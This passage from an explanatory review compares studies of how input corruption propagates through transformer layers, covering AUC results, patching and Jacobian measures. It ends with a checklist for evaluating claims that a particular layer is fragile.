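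However, Hu and colleagues chose layers 52 to 54 from the results on these same questions. On rewrites from another dataset, ReClor, the three-part score had an AUC of 0.926, below the 0.956 for the answer gap alone. Replacing the gain with the outgoing size raised the score's AUC to 0.978, but they devised this version after seeing the first result. Only 15 of the 604 ReClor rewrites failed, so these differences are all imprecise.

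The conclusion can also depend on the output measure. Chan and colleagues applied six kinds of corruption to 300 passages from WikiText-2. At a 30% corruption rate, replacing tokens and replacing words changed GPT-2's generated text about equally (0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the loss was 8.57 for tokens and 7.38 for words. Corrupting characters changed the generated text most (0.883) but produced the lowest loss of the three (7.21). A ranking of layers could also depend on the measure used.

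| Study | What it compared inside the model | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Word probabilities at each layer, patching | None |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Cosine distance between activations, patching | Loss gradients for some weights |
| Chan and colleagues | Similarity and dimension of activations, patching of attention heads | Loss gradients for choosing tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Final probabilities after disturbing each attention step | None |
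| Hu and colleagues | Length and direction of differences between activations | Gradients of the answer gap |
| Patrawala and colleagues | Similarity between layers' additions | Layer Jacobians |

Only Patrawala and colleagues computed layer Jacobians. They used them to find the directions in which a layer reverses or reinforces what the previous layer added, not to predict failures on corrupted text. The other five studies provide evidence about how errors spread, but none tests a ranking by σmax or average gain.

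### Judging a claim that a layer is fragile

1. Does "fragile" mean that the layer enlarges changes, that its representation shifts, that restoring it repairs errors, or that disabling it does damage? These can give different rankings.
2. If the claim rests on a Jacobian, does it use σmax, average gain or relative gain, with the skip connection and the whole text included? A high condition number is not enough.
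3. Were the perturbations within the linear range? If they were token swaps, look for measured output changes.
4. Did every layer receive changes of the same relative size, including ones that occur in real inputs?
5. Does the measurement separate the layer's own effect from that of all later layers?
6. For patching, did the tokens line up, and what happened when the researchers restored every layer or inserted random vectors?
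7. Does the ranking predict damage better than depth, residual-stream length and an untrained copy do?
8. Does the significance test allow for the similarity of neighbouring layers, and did the researchers choose the layer before seeing the test data?
9. Does the same pattern appear in other models and with another output measure?
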